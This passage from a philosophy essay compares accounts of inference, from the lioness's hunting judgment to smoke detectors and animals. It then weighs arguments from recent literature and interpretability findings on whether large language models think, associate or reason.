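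The man may have a vague idea that something about the clerk shows her to be kind. Siegel argues that this can't be the taking that Boghossian requires, because the specific features produce the conclusion, not the vague idea. She proposes instead that inference is a distinctive way of responding to information, and explains it mainly by contrast. If a darkening sky reminds someone to buy light bulbs only because they associate "dark" with "light", they are responding to a concept rather than to the information that it is getting dark.

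This is close to the way a neuron weighs many cues for and against a class. In 2019 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that the simplest inferences are categorisations of this kind. He wanted to explain how animals and infants could draw rational conclusions without language. He developed Donald Davidson's idea that an inference about what to do is fundamentally a judgment about what kind of situation one is in, and proposed that animals make this judgment by similarity.

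Buckner's example is lions hunting giraffes. An adult giraffe can kill a lion with a kick, so lions need to choose their targets carefully. Suppose a lioness sees a giraffe that is limping, alone and on rough ground. None of these facts is decisive, but together they make the scene similar to successful hunts and unlike failed ones. She classifies the giraffe as worth attacking and attacks. A neuron with positive weights for these three cues and a negative weight for a protective herd could make this classification.

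This brings inference closer to classification than any of the other accounts do, but Buckner doesn't count every classifier as making inferences. The comparison has to depend on how the animal represents the situation and on what it wants, so that the features it matches can be its reasons for acting. These features must also fit the animal's environment. The lioness's choice is justified if limping giraffes are in fact easier to catch, but if she went by some irrelevant marking, that would explain her choice without justifying it. Finally, the animal's sensitivity to the similarity has to give it some control over its judgment. For instance, it might hold back and look again when the match is poor. It doesn't need to know which features it is matching.

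A machine that sorts coins by diameter doesn't meet these conditions. Diameter is a good guide to a coin's value, so the machine fits its environment. But it has no desires, and it can't doubt its measurement of a bent coin and weigh the coin instead. The same is true of a single neuron, whose output is just a number until something else uses it.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions exclude the lioness's judgment if it rests only on similarity to past hunts, since similarity is not a logical rule. Experiments with apes show how hard it can be to tell which kind of process led to a choice. Melis describes one, published by Josep Call in 2004, in which an ape knows that one of two cups contains food and then sees that one of them is empty. Many apes immediately choose the other cup without looking inside. They may have reasoned "this one or that one, not this one, so that one", which would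 be a bare inferential transition if their thoughts have parts that mean "or" and "not". Or they may simply have updated a mental picture of where the food could be, which would lead to the same choice.

### The person and her visual system

Almost all of these philosophers distinguish what a person infers from what a part of her works out. A drawn disc that is light at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and upside down it looks like a dent. Someone who assumed that light comes from above would conclude the same from the shading. In 1867 the physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz described the processes behind such perceptions as unconscious inferences. But the person looking at the disc hasn't concluded anything. She may never have thought about where light comes from, and the disc still looks like a bump to her when she knows that the paper is flat. Philosophers call such processes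 sub-personal. If she then judges that the paper has a bump in it, that judgment is her own, and others can criticise her for it.

The distinction isn't the same as the one between conscious and unconscious thought. Smithies imagines someone who goes to bed wondering how a friend will react to a forecast of rain, draws a conclusion while asleep, and wakes up knowing that the friend will cancel their bike ride. Smithies regards this as the person's own inference because it rests on things the person knows and can call to mind when asked how he knows. A person can't call to mind her visual system's assumption about light in this way. The man at the post office is a harder case, because even on reflection he might not be able to say what he responded to. Malmgren (2018), in *Varieties of Inference?*, argues more generally that some justified beliefs are neither clearly inferential nor clearly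 non-inferential.

Boghossian denies that the visual system makes inferences, because nobody is responsible for what it does, though he notes that the point is controversial. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also deny that early vision makes inferences, but because they think its rules concern particular contents, such as light and shade, rather than logical form. They leave open whether the thinker or only a part of her follows a built-in rule, so in their view a sub-personal process could be an inference if it had the right structure.

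### A smoke detector

In a common type of smoke detector, smoke scatters light onto a sensor, and the alarm sounds if the sensor's signal passes a threshold. The detector is in effect a neuron with one input and a sharp boundary. A person who smells smoke and concludes that there is a fire has made an inference. If the detector's signal stands for smoke and its alarm for fire, the detector seems to take the same step.

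None of these accounts counts the detector's alarm as an inference, but the reasons differ. Boghossian's account excludes it because the detector doesn't take smoke to support anything and isn't responsible for a false alarm. Wright requires the thinker to accept one thing for the reason that she accepts another, and the detector doesn't accept anything. Siegel ties inference to a subject whose conclusions reflect well or badly on her rationality, and the detector has no rationality to assess. Kornblith would probably compare the detector to the frog, since it responds the same way to burnt toast every morning.

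Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could agree that the smoke detector has a built-in rule, because it would sound the alarm whenever the signal was high enough, unless something such as a flat battery interfered. But the signal is a single voltage without parts, and the rule is only about smoke. Buckner could agree that the threshold fits the environment, since the manufacturer chose it to do so. But the detector has no aims and no way to hold back when it is unsure.

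Because the reasons differ, the changes that would satisfy each account also differ. A hotel alarm panel might store entries such as "smoke in room 3" and "if smoke in room 3, then fire in room 3". Whenever it has both an entry and an "if" statement that begins with that entry, it adds the part after "then" as a new entry. It would apply the same rule to entries about other things, such as water in the cellar. This panel meets all three of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's conditions if its entries count as mental representations. It still doesn't satisfy the accounts of Boghossian, Wright or Buckner.

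Suppose a dog smells smoke at night and scratches at its owner's bedroom door. Wright and Smithies would readily say that the dog has drawn a conclusion. Buckner could say so too, if the dog recognised a kind of danger and could hold back when the smell was faint. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say it depends on whether the dog's thoughts have parts that a logical rule could apply to. Boghossian would say no, because he doesn't think animals are responsible for what they conclude.

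The accounts disagree partly because they have different purposes. Suppose the hotel panel reports a fire in room 3 when a guest has only burnt some toast. Boghossian wants to know who reasoned badly, and he would answer that it was the people who set up the panel, or nobody. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum want to know what kind of process produced the report, and they could answer, without contradicting him, that it was a valid step from a false premise.

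## Arguments over whether language models infer

Philosophers developed most of their accounts of inference for people and animals, but since 2024 several have argued about language models directly. Some deny that the models think at all. Others say the models think only by association, or that they imitate reasoning without doing any. Those who argue that language models do infer increasingly rely on what researchers have found inside the models.

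### Thinking and being rational

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, give a short argument:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

The conclusion follows, since nothing can be both rational and not rational. In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if its premises entail or support its conclusion. A thinker can be rational in this sense despite occasional mistakes and ordinary human biases.

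Stoljar and Zhang think ChatGPT would fall short because all its premises would be about words. It might go from the belief that "yellow" often follows "bananas are" to the belief that bananas are yellow. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences could be correct, but it would not be thinking about bananas.

Word frequencies can be evidence about the world, though. If a hundred ships' logs mention ice off a certain coast, a historian has good reason to believe there was ice there. But the historian also knows what "ice" means and that captains seldom made up such reports. Stoljar and Zhang could reply that ChatGPT has no such knowledge.

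To support their first premise, they imagine someone whose beliefs never support any of her other beliefs. They find it more sensible to say that she isn't a thinker than that she is an extremely irrational one. Gottlieb and colleagues disagree, and offer an argument of their own:

1. Anyone who is irrational makes incorrect inferences.
2. Incorrect inferences are inferences.
3. Anyone who makes inferences thinks.
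4. Therefore, anyone who is irrational thinks.

Under the main theories of inference, an incorrect inference is still an inference. In Buckner's example, a lioness who misjudges the ground and gets kicked by a giraffe has still made a judgment. Similarly, a mathematics teacher who finds an incorrect inference in a pupil's homework doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference.

This reply doesn't quite refute Stoljar and Zhang, who allow that thinkers make some incorrect inferences. The dispute is about a thinker who makes no correct ones. The teacher can recognise the pupil's mistake as an inference partly because the rest of the homework makes sense. If each line were unrelated to the one before, the teacher might well doubt that the pupil was inferring anything.

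The claim that ChatGPT would not be rational is easier to attack. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that the claim is much weaker if models can represent things in the world as well as words. On the theories they favour, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system uses the information, and the state has the function of carrying it, so that the state can be wrong. Mollo and Millière (2025) argue that training on human ratings can give a model's states this function, because people rate answers partly for factual accuracy.

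A small transformer that learned the board game Othello shows that a network's states can be about more than its text. Researchers trained it only on lists of moves, which don't describe the board, yet they could read the state of each square from its activations. When they edited the activations to flip a square, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board. Later studies found that it relied on many local rules instead of one consistent model of the game. Othello is a small, closed world, and researchers disagree over whether language models represent the real world in a similar way. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude doesn't settle this, because someone who agrees with Stoljar and Zhang can say that the state is about the word "spider" and its links to other words.

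### Minds that only associate

Gottlieb and colleagues don't think that language models reason. They argue that if the models have mental states at all, every step from one state to another is an association:

1. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a mental step, and reasons can't, the step is probably an association.
2. Only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change the steps in language models.
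3. Therefore, these steps are probably associations.

The test builds on Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's contrast between inference and association. On their account, extinction and counterconditioning can break an association, but reasons can't. Extinction is repeated experience of one associated thing without the other. Counterconditioning attaches an opposite value to something, as a shock collar does to leaving the yard. Someone who vomited after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell even after learning that poison, not the fish, made her ill.

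Gottlieb and colleagues then consider how people change a model's behaviour. Suppose a model has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", so that it always continues "sleep" with "furiously". If its developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it will gradually switch to a word like "peacefully". The researchers classify this as extinction. If human raters give low scores to "that's a stupid question" until the model stops writing it, they classify the change as counterconditioning. Users can also change the temperature, a setting for how randomly the system picks tokens. But this doesn't target any particular step, so it reveals as little about the model's steps as an electrode that makes someone think of food whenever she does mathematics would reveal about hers.

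Training can change a language model's steps, but this is weak evidence that they are associations, because training also changes people's inferences. A pupil who concludes "it rained" from "if it rained, the streets are wet" and "the streets are wet" may stop after enough bad marks, but that doesn't make her earlier mistakes associations. The argument therefore depends on the claim that reasons don't affect language models, and the obvious way to give a model a reason is to write it in the prompt.

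### A reason in the prompt

Suppose a model says that Baltimore is the capital of Texas, then withdraws its answer when a user replies that Baltimore is not in Texas. This looks like a response to a reason, and Gottlieb and colleagues admit that conversation is the hardest case for them. They also discuss showing a model 1 paired with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, and asking what goes with 4. Models can find the pattern and answer 9. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that this looks like real learning and not much like association.

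They answer that a model's weights don't change during a conversation. They argue that something can be a thinker's own reason only if the thinker believes it, and that beliefs are lasting states, which a model could store only in its weights. Nothing a user writes can therefore become one of the model's beliefs, or its reason for changing an answer.

Another possibility is that the user's message works by directing the model's attention. But on Siegel's account, attention is open to rational criticism only when the conclusion of an inference controls it, so to apply that account, one would already have to know whether the model makes inferences.

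The argument about weights is too strict. Gottlieb and colleagues count both momentary judgments and lasting beliefs as thoughts. People with severe amnesia can follow a short argument and change their minds, even if they have forgotten it minutes later. If a judgment that lasts a minute can be someone's reason, a model's activations might also serve as reasons, since they, unlike its weights, change with what the user writes.

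A better defence of the view that models only associate is that the prompt changes the model's input, not how the model gets from input to answer. The question about Baltimore is a different input when a correction is added, and a purely associative system can respond differently to different inputs. In a new conversation without the correction, the old answer may come back. An ordinary change of answer is therefore little evidence that the model infers. The defence is less convincing if the prompt contains invented facts and an unfamiliar rule, because the model can't have learned an association for that combination.

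GPT-4's results under altered rules partly support both sides. It got most sums in base 9 wrong although it seemed to understand the rule, but it usually judged correctly what follows from premises that defy common sense. In that model, at least, reasons in the prompt seem to have affected some steps but not others.

A model that changes its answer because of a new reason passes the test as most people would understand it. It fails only if reasons have to be beliefs stored in weights. Gottlieb and colleagues also make the weaker claim that conversation at best leaves the evidence unchanged. But their conclusion requires that only extinction and counterconditioning work, and this is just as unclear if we don't know whether reasons in a prompt work.

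### A Markov kernel and a proof checker

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, objects to the word "reasoning" on other grounds:

1. Reasoning is thinking about something logically and systematically.
2. A language model is a Markov kernel, and any logic in its output is an approximate regularity that it learned from data.
3. Therefore, language models don't reason, and "inference" in the statistical sense is a better word for what they do.

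A Markov kernel is a function that, for each possible input, gives a probability for every possible output. A language model fits this definition, with the text in its limited context window as the input and the next token as the output.

The regularities are what Højer calls approximate invariances. A change to the input that makes no logical difference should leave the output probabilities nearly the same. If $\kappa(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ for input $x$, and $t(x)$ is the altered input, he measures the difference by the total variation distance:

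$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|\kappa(y \mid x) - \kappa(y \mid t(x))\big|.$$

Suppose a model asked about Oliver's kiwis answers 190 with probability 0.9 and 185 with probability 0.1. After the irrelevant remark about smaller kiwis is added, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The distance is then (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3, whereas a perfectly logical system would score 0.

A second measure is whether the model gives a probability close to 1 to any conclusion that follows by a given rule. This works only for prompts that call for one particular conclusion, because if two different conclusions follow, even a model that reasons perfectly can't give both a probability above one half.

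These are useful measures of reliability, but calling a system a Markov kernel doesn't show that it isn't logical. A program with limited memory could check proofs of up to 10,000 characters and print V for valid or I for invalid. Its output depends only on the text in its memory, and it gives the right letter a probability of 1 and the other 0. It is therefore a Markov kernel too, with a distance of 0 for any change that preserves logic. Any program that runs in limited memory and writes one symbol at a time is also a Markov kernel.

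Højer could reply that a programmer guarantees the checker's logic, while nothing in a language model's training enforces logic. This difference is important when deciding which system to trust. But it concerns where the regularities come from, and training could in principle produce a network with the same outputs as the checker. People also learn some of their logic from examples.

A kernel also leaves out how a system gets from input to output. A calculator that looks up its answers has the same kernel as one that works them out. Højer notes that a language model's kernel is implicit, meaning that no table of probabilities exists. Such a table would be impossibly large, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5000}$ different texts of 1,000 tokens. The weights must therefore contain procedures that each cover a great many texts. Højer asks whether this added complexity should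 change how we describe the model. It should if we mean reasoning in the process sense, because that sense is about the procedures.

Replacing "reason" with "infer" wouldn't end the dispute either. Højer prefers "inference" because it has no psychological connotations, and in statistics it means generalising from a sample. Engineers use it for any run of a trained model. But for Boghossian, inference is something a responsible thinker does, so "the model infers" would be as controversial as "the model reasons".

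### The appearance of explanation

Abduction means going from evidence to a hypothesis that would explain it. In an example from Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A language model might suggest that he slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then say that slipping seems more plausible. Floridi and colleagues deny that this is abduction:

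1. Abduction to the best explanation means thinking of possible explanations and comparing them in the light of the evidence.
2. A language model picks likely next tokens, and doesn't check what it writes against the world.
3. Its output looks like abduction because its training text is full of explanations that people wrote.
4. Therefore, the model has a "stochastic core" and only an "abductive appearance".

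Skeptics are probably right about where the style of models' explanations comes from. Models sometimes cite studies or name illnesses that don't exist, which shows that text can have the form of an explanation without any basis.

But the claim about likely tokens describes how the system picks a word after the network has calculated the probabilities, not the calculation itself. Randomness can't be what matters, because at a temperature of zero the system always picks the most likely token, and the network's calculation for a given text doesn't change. Floridi and colleagues themselves observe that a process can look random at one level of description and not at another. A man who wears a suit whenever his morning coin toss comes up heads seems to dress randomly only to people who don't see the coin. Floridi and colleagues also say that a program that calculates the most probable cause of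 a patient's symptoms is effectively inferring the best explanation. So a statistical process can be abductive if it represents the possible explanations and weighs them. Whether a language model does this depends on its internal states, which they don't examine.

Millière and Buckner call a related mistake the redescription fallacy. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, and the fallacy is to conclude that predicting tokens is all the model does. Evolution similarly favours reproduction, but saying that an eye helps an animal reproduce is a poor description of how the eye works.

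Floridi and colleagues also say that the hidden chain of thought in reasoning models comes from the same process of completing text, and that if developers added an "abduction engine", doing so would confirm that current models lack one. They don't consider that training might build something like it into the weights. They do accept that choosing the next word is an inference in a purely statistical sense, which is close to Højer's position.

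### What language contributes

In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) has no objection to saying that language models reason, by which he means only that they produce reasonable conclusions on a wide range of subjects. He sets aside whether they have mental states. In his example, someone puts an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one short leg. GPT-4o predicted that it would roll towards the low side and might fall off. Rothschild finds the answer cogent, though a roll standing on its end would probably stay where it was.

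He then argues that language is what makes this possible:

1. Only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects.
2. Language leaves out irrelevant detail, so there are far fewer possible continuations to choose from.
3. Therefore, language probably makes general reasoning manageable for these systems.

The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up roughly 200 bits, while 15 seconds of low-quality video of the theft take up about 12 million. The video also shows details such as the thief's coat and the colour of the bicycle, which a system that predicts video has to handle. A network that reads the sentence starts with much of the classifying done, because the writer has already sorted the scene into a bicycle, an owner and a theft.

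Floridi and colleagues would instead attribute the same success to imitation, because text contains many finished pieces of human reasoning for a model to imitate and video contains few. Rothschild's comparison of existing systems can't distinguish between the two explanations, because ordinary text is both compact and full of arguments.

He gives examples of systems that would refute him. One has no language training but continues videos in ways that show a good grasp of causes, numbers and people's aims. Another learns new games as quickly as people do. His argument is compatible with Stoljar and Zhang's, since a machine could produce reasonable conclusions without thinking in their sense.

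### The case from inside the models

Some defenders go further than Rothschild. According to Millière and Buckner, Cappelen and Dever argued in 2025 that people reliably recognise when someone answers a question, and that they recognise when language models do so too. They argued that answering a question makes sense only if one has beliefs and intentions, so models have those as well.

This argument relies on behaviour, which can be misleading. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a gigantic database. People would say that this machine answers their questions, but most would probably take that back once they saw the database. Language models aren't such machines, because they write new text and can memorise only a limited amount, but a convincing conversation isn't enough to show this.

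Millière and Buckner's own case is more cautious and uses evidence from inside networks. They use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between steps that depend on particular content, as when a model continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat", and procedures that work for any content, as Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's logical rules do. Their argument is roughly this:

1. On accounts that don't require beliefs or responsibility, a system reasons if it moves between representations by general procedures that are sensitive to structure.
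2. Experiments have found such procedures in transformers.
3. Therefore, transformers can reason in this sense.

The best evidence comes from a 2025 study by Y. Wu and colleagues, who trained a transformer to read simple programs such as "a = 7, d = 4, b = a, c = b" and give the value of one variable. Finding c requires going from c to b to a to 7 and ignoring d. Early in training, the network relied on shortcuts. Later it developed a mechanism that passed information along the chain, whatever the variables and numbers were. The researchers confirmed this by changing the network's activations.

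Gottlieb and colleagues cited earlier work that suggested transformers don't link variables to values in this way, so the new result weakens part of their case. They also say, correctly, that structured representations aren't enough for inference, because a mind could have structured thoughts and still move between them by association.

This is a problem for some of the best-known evidence, such as the step from Texas to Austin inside Claude. That step depends on a particular fact about Texas, so Gottlieb and colleagues could accept all the researchers' findings about it and describe it as two associations in a row. The network that follows variables is harder for them to explain, because no stored link between the variable c and the value 7 could be right for every program.

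However, it is a small network with a specialised task, and language models are messier. G. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models have a general circuit for syllogisms, but that other parts of the model that store knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is false. People have the same weakness and accept invalid arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion. Millière and Buckner conclude that transformers can meet the less demanding standards in principle, "if not in practice". They think the case is still weak on accounts that require a person's attitudes and endorsement.

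Many philosophers also hold that inference requires a thinker to accept the premises, and researchers have struggled to find anything inside models that amounts to acceptance. Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in 2024 that a belief-like state should be mostly accurate, fit with the model's other such states, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model writes. They found that probes trained to recognise true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. The probes had evidently learned a feature that only correlates with truth, such as being a simple, positive sentence. David Chalmers has proposed a research programme called propositional interpretability, which would look for states that resemble beliefs and desires in some respects but need not match the human kind.

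### Findings that would count against each side

Most of these positions imply something about what researchers should or shouldn't find inside a language model:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Stoljar and Zhang: the models don't think | States that are about things in the world and usually support the model's conclusions |
| Gottlieb and colleagues: they only associate | Steps that depend on the form of statements and work for unfamiliar content |
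| Højer: their logic only reflects regularities in data | A procedure that stays valid where similar training texts favour a wrong answer |
| Floridi and colleagues: abduction is only an appearance | States for rival explanations that grow or weaken with the evidence and decide what the model writes |
| Millière and Buckner: transformers can follow general rules | Proof that the mechanisms they cite work only for familiar names and values |

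Some parts of these positions are compatible with any such discovery. If Gottlieb and colleagues insist that a reason must be a belief stored in the weights, nothing in the activations during a conversation can count against their view. Højer's description of a model as a Markov kernel can't be wrong, since it is true of every system of this kind.

It is hardest to say what would change the mind of someone who accepts Boghossian's taking condition. Researchers might find a state that means "this supports that" and show that it helps cause the conclusion. But such a state can also cause the conclusion by mere association, as in Smithies' case of the depressive, and nobody has said what the right kind of cause would look like in a network.
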